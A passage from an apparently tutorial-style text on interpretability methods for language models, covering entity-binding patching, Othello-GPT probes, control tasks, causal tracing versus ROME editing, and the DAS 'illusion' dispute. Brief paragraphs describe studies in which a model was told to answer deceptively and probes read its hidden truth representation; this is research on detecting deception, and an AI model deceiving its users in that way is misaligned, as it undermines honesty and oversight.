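Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and the $w$ terms are weights fitted to data. The positional term is a bell curve centered on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each add to the score of a single group.

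To fit and test the formula, they averaged 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of the three indices. They compared its predictions with the model's output distributions, using a similarity score that is 1 when two distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The table gives scores for the music task, averaged over questions about the first, second and third items in a group.

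| Account of retrieval | gemma-2-2b-it | qwen2.5-7b-it |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Exact position plus the other two mechanisms | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Uniform guess | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The paper treats exact position as the prevailing view, and that account scores below a uniform guess. The comparison is a little harsh, because an account that puts all its probability on one group loses heavily whenever the model picks the group next to it. Blurring the position recovers more than half of the gap between the exact-position account and the full formula in both models. Keeping the position exact and adding the other two mechanisms recovers even more. The older view was therefore wrong in two ways, and leaving out the other mechanisms lowered its score more than treating position as exact did.

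Nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, showed the same overall pattern on two tasks, but only gemma-2-2b-it and qwen2.5-7b-it were tested on all ten. The similarity scores come from those two models on two tasks, and the 20% figure comes from gemma-2-2b-it alone.

Lists with more groups also make longer texts, so text length could have caused the weakening instead of the number of groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler until they were as long as a list of 20. If length were responsible, the padded short lists should have behaved like the long ones, but they behaved almost as they had without padding. When a failure appears only on some inputs, as the IOI circuit's does on DoubleIO and TripleIO, a good general response is to list how those inputs differ from the others and change one difference at a time.

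### Pointer or answer?

The pairs left one confound. When the patched model answered "pie", the activation might have contained a pointer to "pie", as the reflexive mechanism requires. But "pie" was also the right answer to the second prompt, so the patch might have copied an answer the model had already computed.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the confound by changing one word. In the new second prompt Ann loves cod, and "cod" appears nowhere in the original text. A pointer would have no match there, whereas a copied answer would make the model output "cod", which it didn't.

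But perhaps the model avoids answering with words that aren't in its text. To test this, they repeated the patch one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer. This time it output "cod", so nothing in the remaining layers stops it from giving a word that isn't in the text.

This check would miss a block that operates within the one layer it skips, but another experiment in the paper makes such a block unlikely. The researchers went back to pairs in which the answer does occur in the original text and prevented the final token from attending to it. The patched model then stopped giving that answer. If the answer had already been finished, the model would still have given it, because it would not have needed to look anything up.

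When they removed the words that the lexical or reflexive mechanism needed, the model fell back on the blurred position. This may partly explain why earlier results favoured position. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested for position by patching between two lists of boxes. In its published example, the lists share no objects or box labels, so only position could carry over. The paper also tested labels, but on separate pairs of lists, so the mechanisms never competed on the same pair.

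### What other researchers found with the same pairs

A well-designed set of pairs is easy to reuse. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) applied the same design to 22 models and 29 binding tasks. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Thirteen of the models use it the same way in every layer, while the other nine vary it between layers or drop it from some.

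Position had the largest share of the three mechanisms in all thirteen standard models. In all nine hybrids, the largest share belonged to the lexical or the reflexive mechanism. The positional share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5 72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model. (These are shares of the answers that one of the three mechanisms explains, averaged over all places in the list, so they don't conflict with the 20% in the middle.)

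All nine models in the 2025 study use standard RoPE, so their mix of mechanisms partly reflected that design. Comparing finished models can't show what causes the difference, but Enouen and Galhotra also examined three small models trained the same way. Removing RoPE from the layers that attend to the whole text cut the ratio of positional to other answers from 0.30 to 0.14. Limiting how far back some layers could attend, while keeping RoPE in every layer, did not lower the ratio.

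### Templates import guesses

A template limits what an experiment can find. Several early binding studies queried only the last item in a group, where the reflexive mechanism matters least, so they had little chance of noticing it. Most also gave each person or box a single property. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, wrote longer texts in which each person has several, such as a birthplace and a current home. They found that the activations form a grid, with one direction for the person and another for the relation, which a template with only one relation could not have shown.

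The choice of template can also change which mechanism looks most important. Enouen and Galhotra tested a small RoPE model on a task about objects in boxes and found that the lexical mechanism explained 57% of answers and the positional one 18%. They attribute this to a strong lexical bias in the task. A researcher who used only this task could easily conclude that position hardly matters.

Paraphrasing reduces the risk a little. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two tasks with 12 phrasings each, such as "was left in" and "ended up in", and got the same results. They also inserted filler sentences between the groups. The pattern held at first, but as the filler approached 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became less precise. They chose filler with nothing to keep track of, so ordinary prose, which is full of people and objects, could change the mix of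 mechanisms further.

I would vary the template before collecting more samples from it. A researcher can use two or three templates that differ in wording, word order and the item asked for to see whether the result depends on one of those choices, which even a thousand more prompts from the original template can't show.

### Unusual prompts and other mechanisms

A prompt built to separate two explanations can also trigger a mechanism that neither mentions. Models are good at continuing text they have already seen, so if a prompt lists "Box F contains the apple" and ends with "Box F contains the", the model can copy the word that followed the same phrase earlier. Prakash and colleagues avoided this in 2024 by listing "The apple is in Box F" instead.

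In their longer texts, Dai and colleagues avoided direct questions such as "Jose is now living in?" for the same reason. They instead asked "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is the city where Sean lives. This prevents simple copying, but it turns the question into an analogy, which a model might solve differently from a direct question. Running both versions would show whether the choice matters.

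The model also has to be able to do the new task. Llama-7B answered only 66% of the seven-box questions correctly, so an unexpected answer after patching could be an ordinary mistake. In the stories about drinks, Prakash and colleagues used only the 80 samples that the model got right. That makes the results easier to interpret, but it limits the claim to cases the model answers correctly.

### What behaviour can't show

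New inputs without patching would not have settled the binding question, because all three mechanisms produce the right answer to an ordinary question. At most, if the model tended to confuse neighbouring groups, that would have suggested that it represents position imprecisely.

*Slot Machines* (2026) leaves a similar question open. The models it examines represent the current entity and the previous one separately, but make only limited use of the previous entity's representation. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeed on a task that exposes this limit. Their correct answers don't show whether they use that representation more fully or solve the task another way.

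Before writing new prompts, a researcher can therefore fill in a table like the one for Ann and Tim, with a column for each rival explanation. If two columns match for every prompt the researcher can think of, as they might for "outweighed" and "compensated" in the "Mary Park" puzzle, the researcher needs to look inside the model.

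## When to train a probe

Training a probe is often the quickest way to look inside a model. It helps when the rival explanations make different predictions about what information the activations contain, where in the network it appears, or in what form the model stores it. If they make the same predictions, as they did about the "repeated name" flag in the "Mary Park" puzzle, the probe will probably succeed without helping the researcher choose between them.

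The question of form usually involves comparing linear and nonlinear probes. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network with a hidden layer, so it can also detect combinations, such as whether two activations have the same sign. When a nonlinear probe succeeds and a linear one fails, the reason may be the choice of labels rather than a complicated way of storing the information. Researchers concluded that a model called Othello-GPT stored information in a complicated way, but a linear probe later succeeded with different labels.

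### A board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is a game for two players on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of squares, such as "E3, D3", with no board, colours or rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

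Memorised games couldn't explain this, because a second model, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time. The model could have been tracking the board, or could have learned a long list of correlations between moves. These explanations imply different information inside the model, so Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate across layers.

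| Probe | Untrained network | Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The untrained network is a control. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, so a probe can do much better than the 47% error rate from always answering "empty". But the nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one on the untrained network, which suggests that the nonlinear probe wasn't computing the board state itself.

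Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used the board. They adjusted its activations by gradient descent until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors, compared with 2.59).

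So there was good evidence for a board representation, and it seemed to be nonlinear.

### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same trained model but relabeled each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
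|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A small example shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the model stores a number $m$ for a disc, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and a number $t$, which is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour depends on the product of the two:

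| $m$ | $t$ | $m \times t$ | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | White |

A linear probe for "mine" needs only $m$. A linear probe for colour needs weights $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make $am + bt + c$ positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. Adding the first two rows gives $2c > 0$, and adding the last two gives $2c < 0$, so no such weights exist. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer of two units can calculate colour, for example as $|m + t| - 1$, which is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one.

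The same reasoning probably explains why the linear probe for colour reached only about 75% accuracy. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, and a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention heads. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised all of those and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 53% + 47%/2, or 76%. Breaking down the linear probe's errors by label would probably have shown that it failed only at telling black from white, a strong hint about what to try next.

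The model did represent the board, and the linear probes had failed because of their labels. Nanda and colleagues call this a danger of "projecting our preconceptions". In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural labels, because the rules are the same for both players and a move's legality depends only on which discs belong to the current player and which to the opponent. The attention heads were another clue, since some attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's.

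The new labels also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream in every layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about the same as the gradient method's 0.12 and far below the 2.72 without an edit.

### How much the board explains

Later studies have mostly confirmed that language models trained on Othello represent the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the board layout. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, found that linear "mine" and "yours" probes also work for variants of the game with different rules.

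The form of the representation is less settled. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead trained a probe that learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label. It converts the activations into a matrix $B$ and scores each combination as

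$$r_s^\top B f_c$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters, and edits based on it left almost no errors. Lee and colleagues could also recover the ordinary linear directions from its parameters. Both kinds of probe can be used to read and edit the board, so neither test shows that one of them is the model's "real" format. The smaller parameter count is evidence that the 192 directions share some structure.

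The account of how the model computes and uses the board has bigger gaps. From about the middle of the game, the model often had the right moves in an earlier layer than the right board, although Nanda and colleagues expected it to work out the board first. Editing the board still changed the moves in these positions (0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without an edit), so the model may combine the board with simpler shortcuts that work when few squares are empty.

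Another view is that the model relies on many local rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one neuron that pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when somebody has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is sometimes wrong, because B4 or C4 may already belong to the player to move, so other neurons presumably have to correct it.

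Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, using the board and the latest move as inputs, and the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. They then ablated the neurons that were supposed to detect one pattern that makes a square legal. Outside the middle of the board, this reduced the square's probability to below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same square legal. The difference supports the rules, but the low success rate suggests that other mechanisms usually keep the probability from falling that far.

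A model can use local rules and still represent the board. Hundreds of neurons could each apply a narrow rule and write the result to the same "mine" and "yours" directions. Finding those directions with a probe doesn't show whether one general algorithm or many special cases produced them.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello models rely on the board when they learn something new. They fine-tuned each model on small tasks in which the answer depended only on the board, then checked whether it gave matching answers for different move sequences that led to the same board. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and an untrained one scored 0.71. The Othello models tended to treat different boards alike if those boards had the same legal moves. This is evidence about how the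 models learn new tasks, so it doesn't contradict the editing experiments, but it counts against the broad claim that the models understand the game through its board.

The training data matter too, since the clean results come from models trained on random games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work in which a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Nonlinear probes also recovered the board less accurately from Li and colleagues' championship model, with an error of 9.4% at best.

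### Present or used

A model may not use information that a probe can decode, as with the name order in GPT-2 small's layer-8 MLP block. The probe may also have computed much of the result itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. They studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tag 17, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Success on the control task requires memorising the tag for each word. They defined

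$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units removed much of its ability to fit the random task and barely lowered its accuracy on the real one.

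Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about which layer best encodes a property. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may come from making the word easier to identify, which helps a probe guess its part of speech.

Control tasks also rely on an auxiliary assumption, that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The tags are random, but each depends on the word's identity, which the model's activations contain. A probe that is good at extracting information will therefore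 look unselective on this control.

Researchers now often design the control around the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's written reasoning to predict which of them will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how far along each one is. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The scores are AUROCs, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure.)

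These controls don't show that the model uses the information. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by removing a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and measuring how much its word predictions changed. High probing accuracy did not mean that BERT used the property. With this method, a property will look less important than it is if some of the information survives the removal, and more important than it is if the removal damages something else.

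Researchers now ask the same question about parts of a probe. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and examined a probe for truth in the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to list the features that the probe weighted most heavily and those that most affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the features on one list were also on the other.

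They then ablated features from each group. Removing features on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's own output. When the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller: removing shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%. So the probe's top features had some effect on the model's answers, but they were a poor guide to the features the model relied on most.

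Comparing the directions of two probes can mislead in the opposite way. Chawla and colleagues trained one model on both ordinary Othello and a variant that deletes trapped discs. The probe directions for the two games had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67 (identical directions score 1). Yet editing the model's internal board state in the variant worked almost as well with the directions from ordinary Othello as with the variant's own.

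### A procedure for probing

1. **Choose labels from each rival.** Write down what each explanation says the model stores, and train the same kind of probe on each set of labels. In Othello, one set would be black and white, and another would be mine and yours. If a simple formula converts one set into the other, as the turn does here, a nonlinear probe may succeed on both, so the comparison between linear probes is the informative one.
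2. **Fix the probe's capacity in advance.** Start with a linear probe, then add a small hidden layer if it fails. Trying ever larger probes until one succeeds mostly tests the probes.
3. **Run a control.** Train the same probe on an untrained network and on labels that preserve the most likely shortcut. In Othello, the researcher could shuffle the boards among games at the same move number. A probe that does no better on the real labels has learned only what a typical board looks like at that stage.
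4. **Test on shifted inputs.** Use a different template, source of text or stage of the game from the training data. Nanda and colleagues' probes became less accurate towards the end of games, which an overall average of 99.6% would hide.
5. **Intervene along the direction found.** Push the activations along it, predict the exact change in output, and compare the effect with that of random directions of the same length, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does for a probe that predicts whether code will pass its tests. Also check that the model's output still makes sense.

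Researchers often postpone the last step, causal testing. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that can tell legal Othello moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move breaks, but they left causal tests to future work.

### Null results

A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, with these labels and this much data, couldn't extract the information from this layer and token. The information may still be there, as it was when the linear probes for black and white failed. A null result is stronger evidence of absence if the same probe succeeds on something else at the same layer and token, because that rules out a broken pipeline. It is stronger still if a small nonlinear probe also fails and the researcher has tried the labels that each rival explanation implies. Even then, the information could be in another layer or at another token.

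A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the information in more than one place. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour in layer 5, and the probe showed the original colour again one layer later. Nanda and colleagues likewise had to edit several layers before the predictions changed reliably. Someone who edited only one layer could have concluded that Othello-GPT doesn't use its representation of the board.

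The behaviour also needs room to change. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe recovered the true answer perfectly from a model that never gave it in the trials tested. Small pushes along the probe's direction produced no truthful answers in 1,000 trials, which puts the effect of each push below about 0.3 percentage points. But the model already gave no truthful answers without a push, so the experiment couldn't have detected a push that made it less truthful. A larger push might have produced truthful answers, though large pushes can break a model in ways unrelated to the direction.

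## When to patch activations

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations, and patching can test whether the model uses it there. Patching is a good next step after a failed prediction if the researcher already knows that the information is present, has a counterfactual pair that changes it, and is choosing between explanations that disagree about which component or path carries it. The "Mary Park" puzzle meets the last two conditions, because the pair exists and the explanations disagree about how far the "repeated name" flag travels. But nobody has confirmed that the duplicate-token heads write such a flag.

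The choice of prompt pair limits what a patch can find. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the original prompt locates those that deal with the language and may miss the recall of the fact. The pair should also be one for which the rival explanations predict different results, as in the entity-binding study.

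### Scoring a patch

Researchers usually report the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$M$ is the metric, such as a probability or a logit difference. An effect of 0 means copying in a clean activation left $M$ unchanged, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored $M$ to its clean value.

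Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show a model completing "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923, and it falls to 0.001 when they add random noise to the tokens that name the landmark. Suppose that restoring one activation raises it to 0.5. The effect is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.54$$

The same patch scores 0.74 if $M$ is the log odds of "Seattle" instead of its probability. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust logit differences most because each component adds to them more or less directly, whereas its effect on a probability depends on what the other components contribute.

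A logit difference can make a patch that breaks the model look like one that partly restores the clean behaviour. If the clean run favours Mary by 3.5 and the corrupted run favours John by 3.5, such a patch could bring the difference to zero, for an effect of 0.5. Checking the two logits separately would show whether Mary's rose or John's only fell.

### Noising and denoising

**Denoising** copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. **Noising** copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the clean activation was necessary. The two methods can find different components.

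Heimersheim and Nanda give an example with three components, which we can treat as attention heads. A and B feed a later head C, and only C is connected to the output. If an "and" joins A and B, C needs a clean signal from both, but if an "or" joins them, one is enough.

| Circuit | Experiment | Patching A or B alone | Patching C | Heads found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A **and** B | Denoising | No effect, because the other head is still corrupted | Restores the behaviour | C |
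| A **and** B | Noising | Breaks the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour | A, B, C |
| A **or** B | Denoising | Restores the behaviour | Restores the behaviour | A, B, C |
| A **or** B | Noising | No effect, because the other head is still clean | Breaks the behaviour | C |

A researcher who used only noising on the "or" circuit would conclude that neither A nor B matters, although C depends entirely on them. Backup heads can produce this pattern in real models. The "and" pattern can appear when a later head depends on an earlier one.

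Denoising can also make a late component look as if it produces the answer alone. In another of their examples, a toy model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". The corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean value already reflects both clean words. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising finds both the head and the neuron. A successful denoising patch therefore locates a point that the signal passes through, and the earlier components may be just as important.

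### Path patching

When a researcher patches head A, every later component that reads from A sees the change. The result can't show whether A affects the output directly or through head B. Path patching lets only one chosen receiver see the change. Because the residual stream is a sum, the researcher can work out what the receiver would read if only A's contribution were different:

$$h' = h - a_{\text{original}} + a_{\text{replacement}}$$

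The receiver runs on $h'$. Everything else still reads A's original output, though later components do see any change in what the receiver writes.

Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two structures. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B also reads from A and boosts or cancels the signal. Ordinary patching shows that A and B matter in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

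For the "Mary Park" puzzle, a researcher could take the duplicate-token heads' outputs at the extra "Mary" and patch them into only the S-Inhibition heads' inputs during the "Cedar Park" run. If the S-Inhibition heads' outputs barely change, either they don't read the flag or there is no usable flag. If their outputs change a lot but the name movers' contribution doesn't, the "outweighed" explanation becomes more likely.

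There are too many paths to try them all, so it makes sense to patch the whole residual stream first, then single components, then paths. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, describes the usual order for tracing connections. The researcher starts at the output, finds the important edges leading into it, and then does the same for the components those edges come from.

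### Where facts are stored and where edits work

A well-known disagreement about patching concerns factual recall. Meng and colleagues used a kind of denoising called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They added noise to the tokens naming the subject, such as "Space Needle", then restored activations from the clean run to see which ones brought the answer back. The results pointed to MLP blocks in the middle layers, at the subject's last token.

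Meng and colleagues then tried to change facts with ROME, a method that edits the output weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best in the middle layers, with a peak at the 18th. The researchers took this as confirmation that the model stores facts in the MLP blocks of those layers.

That agreement is between averages over many facts, so Hase and colleagues checked whether it holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time. They also used ROME to insert a false answer at nine layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. If it helps to edit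 a fact where the model stores it, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect.

They found that the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was close to zero at most layers and −0.13 at layer 6, the default for this model.

| Used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The table slightly overstates the case. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the last layer's low score, leaving little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several editing goals. Across those conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

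The localisation may be wrong. Causal tracing is sensitive to the amount of noise, and Heimersheim and Nanda mention that with slightly less than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer without any patch. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results when they located facts by setting activations to zero, so the choice of noise can't be the whole problem.

They prefer the other reading, that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing is meant to find where the information is during a normal run, while editing depends on where a change would override it, and a strong enough edit might do that at many layers. To test this, they made the editing task more and more like tracing. Knowing a fact's location hardly helped, even when the goal was to erase or strengthen the fact. The link was clearest when they edited the model to give the right answer despite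 the noise, which is nearly what tracing does, but even then tracing added only about 3 points.

Later work on patching parts of an activation supports this second reading by showing how an edit could succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

### Patching a single direction

A feature such as "which name came first" may occupy only one direction in a component's activations, so researchers sometimes patch that direction and leave the rest alone. If $a$ is the current activation, $a'$ the one from the other input and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

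$$a + (v \cdot a' - v \cdot a)\,v$$

Researchers often find the direction $v$ with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until the patch has the desired effect on the output.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the activation is (−1, 0) on the current input and (1, 0) on the other, and the output depends only on the second number. Changing that number would change the output, even though it is zero for both inputs.

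| Patched | Result | What the output depends on |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two activations differ by $\sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$. Because the activations differ in the ignored number, the patch switches on the dormant number, which neither input does by itself.

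In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda found this in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the name-order signal in the layer-8 MLP block and in the residual stream just after it. They then removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect later computation. For the MLP block, this is the part its output weights map to zero, and for the residual stream, they used the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries.

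| Patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

(A reduction above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average.)

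The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the ignored part, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random ones, so finding such a direction is weak evidence about what the block has learned. MLP blocks have plenty of room for these directions. This one maps 3,072 activations to 768 output dimensions, so its output weights ignore at least three quarters of the activation space.

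The same geometry applies to editing. "Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" closely approximates ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening along one direction. The intervention almost completely stopped working without the part of that direction that doesn't affect the MLP layer's output. The paper argues that most MLP layers on the route between two communicating components will contain a usable direction of this kind. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can change the answer, but it is only weak evidence that the layer normally supplies the answer. This explains why editing is a poor check on causal tracing, but it doesn't show that tracing found the right layers.

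### The dispute over "illusions"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They don't dispute the measurements. In their own run, patching the residual stream direction flipped about 70% of answers, and patching the MLP direction flipped 4%. They take the 4% to mean that DAS found nothing in the MLP block.

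They also distrust the logit-difference score. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log odds halve but the model's answer doesn't change. Makelov, Lange and Nanda had argued that partial effects matter because several components in this circuit contribute to the answer, so three components that each removed half the logit difference would together change it.

Wu and colleagues point out that each DAS direction in the factual recall experiment was trained on a single pair of facts, which makes it easy to find a meaningless direction that works for that pair. That is a good criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't affect the comparison with ROME, which didn't use DAS.

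Wu and colleagues base their main technical argument on a toy network from the original paper. For an input $x$, the hidden values are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. The third value carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with only the part that affects the output keeps just 20% of the effect, so the test would reject a good direction.

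The 20% figure depends on leaving that part shorter than length 1. That part has the full effect when rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires. Wu and colleagues say that this would strengthen their point, but by the arithmetic, rescaling weakens it. The test still can't separate the two directions in this network, because the supposedly illusory direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also passes after rescaling. This is less surprising given that Makelov, Lange and Nanda had already noted that the distinction is artificial there and that rotating the hidden values reverses the two directions' roles.

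Researchers still disagree about the explanation. The MLP block could contain two real name-order signals that cancel, and patching one direction would separate them. Makelov, Lange and Nanda think this is unlikely, partly because the same thing can happen with random weights. Wu and colleagues consider such directions a normal part of how networks represent information.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) offer a more practical test of a learned direction: comparing the effect of patching it with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. To a first approximation, the effects of patching each of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. In the two-dimensional example, one diagonal contributes +1 and the other −1, which gives the zero in the table. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect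 than patching the whole activation only if the remaining directions have an opposing effect on the output.

DAS tends to find such directions because its usual training objective rewards a larger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models, using the last state before the output. Copying that whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. Ordinary DAS exceeded that effect on almost all tasks. For one set of film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as swapping the whole review did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input instead of maximizing the effect.

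By this standard, all of the MLP direction's 46.7% is excess, because patching the whole activation gave −8%. The residual stream direction exceeds the whole activation by only 17 points out of 141. Both results support the original verdicts. The dispute is still open on whether two real signals cancel each other, since patching the whole activation would show no effect in that case either.

### Changing two heads at once

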